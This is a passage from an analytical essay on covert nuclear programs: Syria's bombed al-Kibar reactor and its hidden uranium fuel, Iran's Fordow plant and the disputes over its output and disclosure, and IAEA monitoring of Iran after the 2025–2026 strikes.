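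Oleson quotes an account in which four F-15s and four F-16s flew along the Syrian–Turkish border while Israel electronically blinded Syria's air defenses. Within 13 minutes they had dropped 17 tons of explosives, and the reactor hall collapsed. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel into the reactor.

Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018. The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007 but told the public nothing for seven months, because it feared that confirming the raid would pressure Assad to retaliate. Syria's denials probably also made retaliation less likely, since a government that says it lost an ordinary military building has less to avenge. If so, the secrecy meant to protect the reactor also lowered the risk of retaliation for bombing it.

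Syria immediately began removing the evidence, working at night or under tarpaulins. On October 10 it blew up what was left of the building, and by the end of the month it had covered the site with earth. The demolition removed the light outer structure and exposed the heavy concrete inside, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for heat exchangers. The exposed structures matched the computer model. Syria then put up a metal building there and started to connect the pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometers away, which would have given the pump house an innocent purpose.

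Outside analysts identified the building shortly after Israel bombed it. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, published on October 23, picked it out in a commercial satellite image from August 10. They suggested that it housed a reactor and that a pump station about 780 meters away was for cooling. They already knew that Israel had bombed something in the area. Within three days, their institute reported that Syria had dismantled the building and buried its foundations.

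IAEA inspectors reached the site in June 2008. Their samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. According to the Jewish Policy Center, Syria said the particles came from Israel's missiles. That was hard to believe, because munitions normally use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria obstructed the investigation for years, and in 2010 Albright and Brannan argued that the agency should demand a special inspection. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board then found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*.

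### What inspectors found after Assad

In 2024, shortly before his fall, Assad let inspectors take samples at three places thought to be connected with the reactor. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi gave the results to the agency's board in September 2025. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that inspectors had found processed natural uranium at one of the three places, and that some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an intermediate product in making reactor fuel. By the time Grossi presented the results, Syria's new government had promised unrestricted access.

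The largest discovery came after Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA on July 17, 2026, about an undeclared site outside Damascus. Inspectors visited it in August. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes of it was in 8,808 finished fuel rods (Okaz, *تقرير سري لـ«الذرية»: بنية دير الزور السورية تتوافق مع مفاعل نووي*), and the rest was scrap and waste. At another location they saw large quantities of graphite (Axios, 2026, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*).

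The fuel fills a gap in the case American officials made in 2008, when a reporter asked where Syria would have got its uranium and they had nothing they could share. Israel destroyed the only installation that could have made plutonium, but the fuel survived and lay hidden for almost 19 years. Syria could not use the fuel for a bomb without a reactor, so the raid still worked, though it left Syria with fuel for another attempt.

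According to unnamed officials quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Israel knew about at least some of this material before the inspectors did. They described a store called "Site 99", apparently the same place, whose entrances Israel bombed soon after Assad fell. Syria's new officials reportedly said they had not known it held nuclear material. The account is not reliable in every detail, since one American official said the store held yellowcake, a uranium powder, but the IAEA reported metal.

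In a confidential report of September 1, 2026, the IAEA dropped the "very likely" and confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor at al-Kibar and making its fuel elsewhere in the country. Excavation at the site had uncovered cooling works consistent with a reactor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the IAEA linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities". The lack of a reprocessing plant had been a main reason US intelligence had low confidence in 2007 that the reactor was meant for weapons. The plans don't show that Syria built such a plant, and the IAEA has not claimed that Syria ever separated plutonium, but the finding makes a weapons purpose more likely than it looked in 2007.

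Grossi said the reactor was almost complete and "very efficient" at making material for weapons, but that intentions "cannot be judged". Four Arab states proposed that the board close the file. Britain supported them, although its statement to the board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), noted that the origin of the uranium was still unexplained. North Korea's part is also unsettled, and Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate it further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

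## Iran at Fordow: a secret plant inside a mountain

Iran built its second enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near the village of Fordow, about 20 km north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iraq and Syria had built their secret plants on the surface, where an air raid could wreck them once a rival knew what they were. Fordow stayed secret until September 2009, and the rock above still protected it after that. Iran then let inspectors in, finished the plant and ran it for years.

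### The Al Ghadir project

Albright, Pabian and Stricker give the fullest account of the plant's origin in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (2019), which draws on documents that Israel took from a Tehran archive in 2018. They read these as showing that the plant began as Al Ghadir, part of a military program called the Amad Plan that aimed to build five nuclear weapons. A 2002 schedule called for the plant to be ready by March 2004, though work had barely begun.

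The planners first meant to start from natural uranium, but they changed the plan around 2001. Under a draft agreement, the civilian Atomic Energy Organization of Iran would supply uranium enriched to 3%, and the Defense Ministry would enrich it to over 90%. Since most of the separative work comes at the low levels, starting from 3% material would have roughly tripled the military plant's potential annual output.

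Iran cut back the Amad Plan in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq and the IAEA began intensive inspections in Iran. At some point after that, the military handed the site to the civilian organization, and neither told the IAEA.

Iran gave a different account in a letter of October 28, 2009, quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). Iran wrote that as threats of attack grew, it prepared "contingency centers" for various organizations. Because the threatened targets included its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, its atomic energy organization asked for one of these centers so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. According to Iran, the organization received Fordow in the second half of 2007 and only then started to build the enrichment plant there.

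The date when work on Fordow began is not fully settled. The IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work had started in 2006. US officials said only that construction began before March 2007. An article at Common Dreams (2009) argued for a later start, citing a November 2007 US intelligence estimate that Iran had halted its weapons program, including secret enrichment work, in 2003. But the estimate is weak evidence about Fordow, because American analysts were already watching the site then and did not yet know its purpose.

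The satellite images are also consistent with Iran's account, since they show tunneling and Iran agrees that the tunnels predate the plant. The archive's drawings are harder to reconcile with that account, because they match the tunnel entrances and one plan fits centrifuge cascades into the main hall. Albright and his colleagues learned of some other documents only from Israeli officials, who had an interest in the conclusion. But if the drawings are genuine, Iran planned an enrichment plant in these tunnels years before it says it did.

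### What 3,000 centrifuges could make

The archive plans show a main hall 250 meters long and 13 meters wide. The tunnels leading to it have traps to catch blast and debris if bombs hit the entrances. Outside estimates commonly place the halls under 80 to 90 meters of rock. In 2009 inspectors confirmed that Iran was building the plant to hold 16 cascades with a total of about 3,000 centrifuges, which would initially be IR-1s, Iran's oldest model.

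Fordow was designed to hold far too few centrifuges to fuel a power station. Natanz, by comparison, was designed for about 50,000. Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists, calculated in Nuclear Engineering International that Fordow would need close to a century to enrich one year's fuel for an average 1,000-megawatt reactor.

How quickly Fordow could make material for a bomb was more contested. Yearly output equals the number of centrifuges, times the separative work each does in a year, divided by the work needed per kilogram of product. A state with plenty of uranium but few centrifuges can reduce the work per kilogram by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste contains 0.5% uranium-235, a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 154 separative work units (SWU), compared with 202 in Holdren's example. The plant then uses nearly twice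 as much natural uranium.

The main disagreement was over how well the centrifuges worked. Barzashka and Oelrich divided the recorded output of Natanz by the number of machines listed as enriching there and got 0.44 SWU per machine per year. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment*, Albright and Brannan (2009) replied that many of the listed machines were idle or broken. Between June and October 2009, the number listed fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, yet daily output stayed the same.

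| Estimate for 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges | SWU per centrifuge a year | Weapons-grade uranium a year, from natural uranium | The same, from low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzashka and Oelrich | 0.44 | About 8 kg | About 28 kg |
| Albright and Brannan, cautious case | 0.6–0.7 | 12–14 kg | About 36–42 kg |
| Albright and Brannan, newer cascades | 1.0–1.5 | 20–30 kg | About 60–90 kg |
| Archive plan, as Albright and colleagues report it | Not given | Under 10 kg | About 30 kg |

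For Albright and Brannan's two cases, the last column is three times the output from natural uranium. They estimated that one weapon needs 15 to 25 kg of material. Barzashka and Oelrich used the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. They calculated that Fordow would need more than three years to make enough for one bomb from natural uranium, while Albright and Brannan estimated that it could take about one year.

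Barzashka and Oelrich concluded that the plant by itself suited neither a civilian program nor a military one, and suspected that Iran planned several like it. A simpler explanation, based on the archive plan, is that a plant fed with uranium already enriched to 3% can be small and still enrich enough for one or two weapons a year.

But by 2009 the IAEA was inspecting Natanz, the obvious source of that uranium, and would probably have noticed if Iran took any. Albright and Brannan thought Iran would have planned for that. Once Iran openly raced to build a bomb, it would need somewhere to finish enriching while other governments decided whether to attack. A secret plant would be best, but the mountain could still protect it if rivals knew about it. They expected bombs to hit Fordow's entrances but thought an air attack would probably destroy the shallower halls at Natanz.

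### How the secret came out

Unlike Iraq and Syria, Iran did not take the precaution of keeping air defenses away from its hidden plant. In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain, according to a Ynetnews report that drew on an interview with the agency's director, Leon Panetta, in Time's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*.

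For years, Western agencies disagreed about what the tunnels were for. Albright and colleagues report that one government saw more suspicious work in satellite images in late 2007, and that another added information, probably from a human source. In early 2009 the agencies learned that Iran was installing equipment for centrifuges, such as cascade piping, and they became highly confident that the site was an enrichment plant. A US State Department cable, *Existence of a Covert Uranium Enrichment Facility in Iran* (2009), described the site as known only to the most senior officials of Iran's atomic organization.

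In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials explained why they had not exposed the plant earlier. They said a tunnel in the early stages of construction could have had many uses, so an early accusation would have let Iran claim an innocent one. They waited until the equipment left no doubt about the plant's purpose. A reporter pointed out that a nearly finished plant is harder to get rid of than one just begun.

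The Americans learned that Iran knew the plant had been discovered. The officials would not say how Iran had found out, or give a date more exact than "fairly recently". Because Iran might now disclose the plant first, the United States, Britain and France put together a detailed joint briefing for the IAEA, starting that summer.

On Monday, September 21, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5%. It cited its right to protect sensitive facilities with "passive defense systems" and promised more information "in an appropriate and due time". The letter contained so little detail that the State Department could only assume Iran meant the plant near Qom.

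President Barack Obama told Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant on Wednesday. American, British and French intelligence officers briefed the IAEA in Vienna on Thursday. On Friday, September 25, Obama publicly accused Iran alongside the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown. Obama said the plant's size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program", according to Crail's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. American officials did not claim that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and they stood by their 2007 judgment that it had suspended its weapons program in 2003.

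### The first inspection

Inspectors visited the plant on October 26 and 27 and found construction at an advanced stage, with pipes, cables and mounting pads in place but no centrifuges. The IAEA reported that Iran had given them access to every area and that the plant matched the design information Iran had supplied. It also said that Iran still had to explain the plant's purpose and history.

Albright and his colleagues describe details of the visit that are not in the IAEA's public report. One hall had piping suited to low-enriched uranium. In the other, Iranian workers were tearing out the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium would enter the cascades. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens to heat the uranium containers. Some inspectors did not believe them, because Iran had years of experience with such equipment at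 Natanz.

The size of the feed area was a clue because it was too small for the large containers that can hold natural uranium. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction. Some inspectors therefore concluded that Iran had built the second hall to enrich uranium from 20% to 90% in two steps, and was now hurrying to convert the hall. Albright and colleagues find this convincing but acknowledge contrary evidence, including a drawing, reportedly from 2007, that shows cascades for low-enriched uranium. They suspect the drawing was part of a cover story. That is possible, but Iran may also have changed its plans between 2003 and 2009.

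Iran then revised the plant's declared purpose three times by early 2012. It first said the plant would enrich uranium to 5%. A year later it proposed to use half the space for research on new centrifuges, and in June 2011 it said the plant would enrich uranium to 20%. In its fourth declaration, it said the plant would produce both 20% and 3.5% enriched uranium.

### When did Iran have to tell the IAEA?

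Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said Iran had to report the plant six months before putting uranium gas into it, and had done so 18 months ahead. He was relying on the 1976 version of Code 3.1, the rule on when a state must report a new facility. That version normally required a report 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the early 1990s the IAEA decided this gave inspectors too little time to prepare, and began requiring states to report as soon as they decided to build.

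Iran accepted the new version in February 2003. In March 2007 it announced a return to the old one, saying its parliament had never ratified the change. Common Dreams attributes the decision to American threats against Iran's nuclear sites earlier that year.

The IAEA held that Iran could not change the rule on its own, because the safeguards agreement requires both parties to consent to changes. The rule therefore still applied even if Iran had decided to build the plant only in late 2007. Acton (2009) added in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original version either, so Iran could not credibly claim that ratification was essential.

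It is less clear how serious the breach was. Six months before Fordow became public, the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) called Iran's return to the old 180-day rule inconsistent with its obligations under the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany a safeguards agreement. But the IAEA had accepted that rule for some 22 years, so the adviser found it difficult to call Iran's return to it a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The lawyer Dan Joyner went further, arguing that subsidiary arrangements may not be legally binding. Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, disagreed with him but still thought it debatable whether Iran had complied with its safeguards agreement.

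The IAEA had the stronger argument over Code 3.1, since a rule is of little use if a state can drop it before starting to build. Whichever version of the code applied, building Fordow also violated the UN Security Council's requirement, in force since 2006, that Iran suspend all enrichment-related work.

A breach of the reporting rule does not prove that Iran meant to run the plant in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* argued that the timing of the construction and the announcement did not prove that Iran intended to deceive, though it raised "many troubling questions". Iran said the plant would start up in 2011, so by its own reading of the rules, Iran still had time to report it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., allies to press Iran for free access to facility* reported that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic organization, thought Iran did not have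 to disclose the plant for another year.

Iran's letter of September 21 cannot settle whether the plant was meant for weapons. According to the Americans, Iran sent it after learning that the plant had been discovered, which would have given it a reason to report the plant whatever it had planned before. The evidence for a weapons purpose comes mainly from the archive and from what some inspectors saw in the second hall.

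### The zone of immunity

Fordow could deter an attack on Natanz as well as replace it if it were destroyed. Barzashka and Oelrich explained that an attacker would gain less from bombing Natanz if Iran could enrich uranium to weapons grade elsewhere. Other governments threatened Natanz because it could help make a bomb, so a backup would discourage an attack only if it could also help make one. Even a purely civilian program that wanted this protection would build a backup of a size suited to weapons, so Fordow's size is poor evidence of Iran's intentions.

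The IAEA's board rebuked Iran on November 27, 2009. Two days later Iran announced ten more enrichment plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued for taking the plan seriously, though many in the West dismissed it as a boast. If Iran built and declared such plants, according to the piece, the main danger would shift from enrichment at a secret site to a race to enrich uranium at several known, protected sites after Iran expelled the inspectors during a crisis.

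In early 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", the point at which Iran would have enough of its enrichment work inside Fordow that an Israeli attack could no longer stop it. Iran could reach that point without deciding to build a weapon. The United States could wait longer because it had bombs of about 14 tonnes designed to penetrate deep underground, and bombers to carry them. Israel had neither, so waiting meant depending on an American president to act later.

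The argument made sense for a government that had to act alone, but it left out two risks Iran faced at Fordow. Inspectors visited regularly, so Iran could not easily have made weapons-grade uranium there without alerting them. An attacker could also bomb the tunnel entrances, which would interrupt work even if the centrifuges survived. Israel did not attack in 2012. Iran could no longer use Fordow unnoticed once the plant had been exposed, but the mountain's protection meant it could still use the plant openly, and both sides had to plan for that.

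### The 2015 deal and its collapse

By early 2014 Iran had installed about 2,700 centrifuges at Fordow and was using 696 of them to enrich uranium to nearly 20%. The 2015 nuclear deal stopped this enrichment but did not close the plant. Iran turned it into a research center under IAEA monitoring, with 1,044 centrifuges left in one wing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A few of the machines separated stable isotopes, which are not nuclear material, in a project with Russia.

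Albright and his colleagues criticized the arrangement because Iran kept a deeply buried plant it had no credible civilian need for and could restart enrichment there fairly quickly. Their institute wanted the isotope work moved to Natanz. Western negotiators had tried and failed to get Fordow closed. Instead, the deal stopped uranium enrichment at the plant and let inspectors monitor it, but only while the deal lasted.

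The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019. By late 2022 it was enriching uranium there to 60%. In 2024, The Washington Post's *Iran signals a major boost in nuclear enrichment at key site* reported that inspectors had confirmed new construction inside the plant. The planned expansion could let Fordow produce several bombs' worth of material every month, according to a technical analysis given to the newspaper. Much of the gain came from newer centrifuges, which enrich more uranium in the same space, so the size of the tunnels no longer limited Iran to a bomb or two a year.

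By June 2025, foreign governments had known about the plant for well over a decade, and it was still running. Just after Israel went to war with Iran that month, Nephew (2025) judged in *The United States May Destroy the Fordow Enrichment Plant* that any successful attack on Iran's nuclear program would have to eliminate Fordow, but that eliminating Fordow would not be enough on its own.

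## Iran since June 2025: what bombing reached and what inspectors lost sight of

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran announced that it had built another enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, including Fordow. They also ended the inspections that other governments had relied on to know how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was stored.

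### The strikes of June 2025

Israel struck first at Natanz and Isfahan. Newsmax's *IAEA Chief* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that by June 19 Israel had destroyed one working enrichment plant and stopped another by cutting off its power. Israel had also damaged four buildings at Isfahan, including the plant that makes uranium gas for the centrifuges. Grossi, the IAEA's head, thought then that the underground spaces at Isfahan had escaped damage.

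Fordow was the third working plant, and Israel had no bomb that could reach its halls. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported that the United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan with 14 bunker-busting bombs on June 22. Satellites could photograph the surface at Fordow afterward, but not the halls inside the mountain.

The strikes did significant damage to Iran's nuclear facilities but did not destroy them all. By the IAEA's count, they missed 13 of the country's 22 declared facilities. Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Some official accounts do not fit this evidence. Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Nuclear Site Access*, published in December 2025, reported that the Pentagon claimed the "complete destruction"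 of Iran's nuclear facilities, while Iran's ambassador to Russia spoke of "insignificant damage".

In written testimony to Congress in 2026, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, made the narrower claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. This is easier to believe, though NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, a Bloomberg story, noted that the Trump administration had offered little evidence for its claims about the damage. The IAEA could not check those claims because Iran did not let inspectors into any of the bombed plants.

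Her claim also does not cover the uranium that Iran had already enriched. The Arms Control Association judged that the stock enriched to 60% likely survived. If so, the bombing destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium but left Iran with material it had spent years enriching.

### What the second war added

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which most experts thought was years away, according to NDTV. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but by mid-November there was still no settlement.

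The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 4, 2026) is the best public record of the nuclear sites that were hit. The agency relied on letters from Iran and on commercial satellite images.

| Site | Hit in June 2025 | Damage reported from February 28 to early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Both enrichment plants | Entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant, and some non-nuclear buildings |
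| Fordow | Enrichment plant | None listed |
| Isfahan | Four plants for uranium conversion and fuel; Iran says the tunnels and the new enrichment plant too | None listed |
| Khondab, near Arak | Unfinished reactor and heavy-water plant | Heavy-water plant, severely |
| Bushehr | Not hit | A structure about 350 meters from the power reactor |

By this record, the second war did less new damage to the nuclear program than the first. At Natanz, the agency could see damage to the entrance buildings, but not what had happened below ground. A blocked entrance can keep a plant out of use without destroying the equipment inside.

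### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past production. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten significant quantities, so officials and newspapers often describe it as enough for ten weapons. Iran also had almost 8,600 kg of uranium gas enriched to lower levels.

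The figure of 440.9 kg is the last estimate of Iran's uranium stock from before the war, though news reports still present it as current. Since then, bombs may have destroyed some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved some or enriched it further. The agency wrote in June 2026 that it could provide no information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

The most likely place for much of the uranium is the tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran stored material enriched to 20% and 60% before the war. Grossi said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was still there. In September, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, reported that the IAEA believed more than 200 kg remained at one unnamed site. That alone would be nearly enough for five weapons by the IAEA's measure.

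On February 6, 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in satellite images, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The vehicles could have been removing uranium, but they could also have been clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance against another attack. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal military attack.

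The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. By November 2026, inspectors had not verified Iran's stock for 17 months. The agency calls this a loss of continuity of knowledge, meaning it no longer has an unbroken record of where the material is. When inspectors return, they will have to rebuild that record by finding the containers and measuring what is in them.

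The number of surviving centrifuges is also unknown. Since February 2021, Iran has kept inspectors out of the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so they had lost track of the total before the war. One cascade of advanced machines would be enough to finish enriching the 60% uranium. To rule out a secret plant, the agency would therefore have to account for thousands of machines and parts that it hasn't counted in more than five years.

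### The plant declared a day too late

On June 12, 2025, Iran announced an enrichment plant that would have been its fourth. It presented the plant as retaliation for the board's resolution and at first did not say where it was. A week later Grossi said it was at Isfahan, but he could not specify where in the large nuclear complex there. Inspectors had planned to visit on June 13 but cancelled when the bombing began.

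Inspectors have still not seen the enrichment plant. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant had come under military attack, but did not say exactly where it was or whether it had held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). If they are right, the plant and much of the uranium enriched to 60% could be in the same mountain.

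The IAEA might have known more if Iran had followed the early-reporting rule at issue in the dispute over Fordow, but Iran had stopped applying it in February 2021. When Iran declared the new plant, it said that construction was finished and it would soon install the equipment.

In February 2026 the agency offered to start by examining the plant's design documents at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization, so that nobody would have to enter a damaged tunnel. By November it had seen neither the documents nor the plant. In its November 13 report, the agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" and that it did not know whether the plant contained nuclear material.

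### How the inspections shrank

Before June 2025, inspectors worked in Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times. The IAEA withdrew them at the end of June because it considered Iran unsafe. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Iran then let inspectors back into some sites. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the first strikes had not hit. The other was a power station in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed plants. The second war stopped inspections again, and inspectors had less access afterward. In June 2026 the agency reported that it had been able to inspect only the Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to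 let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was also the only site inspected in the quarter before the agency's board met in November.

The November report states that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. Inspectors who can't measure the material can't rule out a diversion, even if every container is where Iran left it, so the statement doesn't mean that the agency has found one. Evidence of diversion would be, for example, a container missing from a sealed store or enriched particles at a place where Iran had declared no uranium.

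Grossi drew the same distinction in January 2026. He said he might eventually have to admit he had no idea where the material was, but he had not reached that point, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*. The agency's knowledge shrank in the following months. A refusal to let inspectors in is weak evidence either way, because a state secretly making a bomb would keep them out, but a state that feared another air raid might do the same.

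### Iran's case against inspections under threat

Iran gave the second explanation in a letter to the IAEA dated February 2, 2026. It said the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". It added that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation.

This argument reflects a real military problem. The IAEA wants Iran to report the condition of each bombed plant and the location of its uranium, and then to let inspectors check. An attacker would want the same information to learn what its bombs had missed. The agency sends its reports to its member states, including the United States, and newspapers often obtain them within hours.

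Iran also argues that the agency's findings help to justify attacks. In September 2026 it circulated a diplomatic note pointing out that Israel had attacked one day after the board's resolution of June 2025, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026). The second war also began one day after the agency's report of February 27, 2026. This timing doesn't show that the resolution or the report caused an attack. Air campaigns this large take far longer than a day to prepare, and the United States and Iran were still negotiating in February. But a government that had already decided to attack could still use a critical report to win support.

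Grossi replied on February 3 that Iran could not make its legal duty to cooperate conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". The agency holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force in wartime and that neither Iran nor the agency may suspend it alone. Grossi has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran accuses the agency of failing to condemn the attacks on Iranian facilities.

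On practical matters the agency has been more flexible. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on September 9, 2025, that set out procedures for inspections and required Iran to report on the bombed sites. Later that month, UN sanctions on Iran returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Iran formally ended the agreement on November 20, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear program. A year later Grossi was proposing "gradual measures" toward the inspectors' return and promising to protect confidential information.

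Iran also argues that inspecting the bombed sites is unsafe. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board in September 2026 that safe access was "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi responded to such claims by saying that Iran should admit inspectors to confirm them. The safety argument is weaker than the argument about another attack, because danger at the bombed sites cannot explain why Iran would not show the new plant's design documents in Tehran. Fear of another attack could explain that, since the documents might reveal the plant's location.

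Iran was attacked in the first war despite near-daily inspections, and again in the second after keeping inspectors away from the bombed plants. It nevertheless hardened its position, arguing in early November 2026 that it was not legally required to accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack.

By then the board had voted, on September 9, to send the matter to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with 23 states in favor, eight abstaining, and Russia, China and Niger against. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed the alleged breach on the attacks. The attacks cannot explain the original finding, which the board made before they began and which concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. The ministry's claim fits the later dispute over access better.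 The council met on October 27, but Russia and China can veto any action against Iran.

### Pickaxe Mountain from the outside

About 2 km south of the Natanz enrichment complex, Iran has dug tunnels into a granite peak called Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain. The project dates from 2020, when saboteurs hit a centrifuge workshop and Iran said it would move such work underground. Iran describes the site as a factory for making and assembling centrifuges, but IAEA inspectors have never been inside.

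i24NEWS's *Israel believes Iran moved nuclear centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* puts the tunnels more than 100 yards down, or about 91 meters, and deeper than Fordow. The difference may be small, since common estimates for Fordow go up to 90 meters. Even so, the largest American penetrating bomb might not destroy the site completely, according to analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, whose view Gulf News' *New satellite images show Iran expanding fortified underground site near Natanz* reported.

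i24NEWS was passing on a Wall Street Journal report that Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in the fall of 2025. If that is true, Iran may have kept a large part of its enrichment equipment through both wars, out of reach of most bombs.

In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, CSIS examined six years of images, the latest from August 9, 2026, and found more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year (Bermudez 2026). Iran raised and hardened the tunnel entrances, paved the roads between them and flattened the heaps of excavated rock. CSIS concluded that the digging was largely over and that workers were probably fitting out the interior.

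CSIS could "neither refute nor substantiate" the Israeli claim about the centrifuges, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain*. But CSIS thought the site probably could not yet enrich uranium. Construction was continuing, security inside the site had not increased, and the only vehicles in the images were construction vehicles.

The first reason is the strongest, because centrifuges need clean and stable surroundings and builders would get in the way. The other two assume that Iran would behave as expected, and Iraq at Tarmiya and Syria at al-Kibar did not. CSIS itself cautioned that it would need to follow activity day by day to learn the site's normal routine. A truck carrying crated centrifuges could look much like a truck carrying pipes, especially in images taken days apart.

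CSIS's reading and the Israeli claim are compatible. Iran could have stored centrifuges in finished tunnels while workers prepared other tunnels, and stored centrifuges use no power and give off no heat. A small working plant would not be much easier to detect, because it draws little power.

The site's purpose is just as hard to determine from the surface. CSIS suggested that Iran might be building the centrifuge factory it had announced, an enrichment plant for its 60% uranium, or a replacement for the bombed metal and conversion works at Isfahan. Any of the three would need strong entrances and good roads. In September 2026 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not establish what was happening there and that the IAEA should verify it on the ground, but NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* reported that Iran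 never arranged the visit.

### Rebuilding, or building elsewhere

Grossi told the Security Council on October 27, 2026, that the agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the facilities damaged in either war. His statement matches Gabbard's testimony and weakens the American argument that the second war was needed to stop a revived program.

But Grossi's statement covered only the damaged facilities. The Israeli news site Davar noted that he did not mention Pickaxe Mountain or the other places where Israel and the United States suspect Iran has moved its work. The agency had reported in February that even at the damaged plants at Natanz and Fordow, it could see activity but could not tell what it was for. Grossi himself said that seeing no repairs was no substitute for going inside, according to Fakti's *IAEA*.

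A state whose known plants have been bombed also has good reason not to repair them. Its rivals watch those sites closely and could strike again if they see repairs. Work at a new or unfinished site would be safer, so the lack of repairs at Natanz and Fordow is only weak evidence that Iran has stopped its nuclear work.

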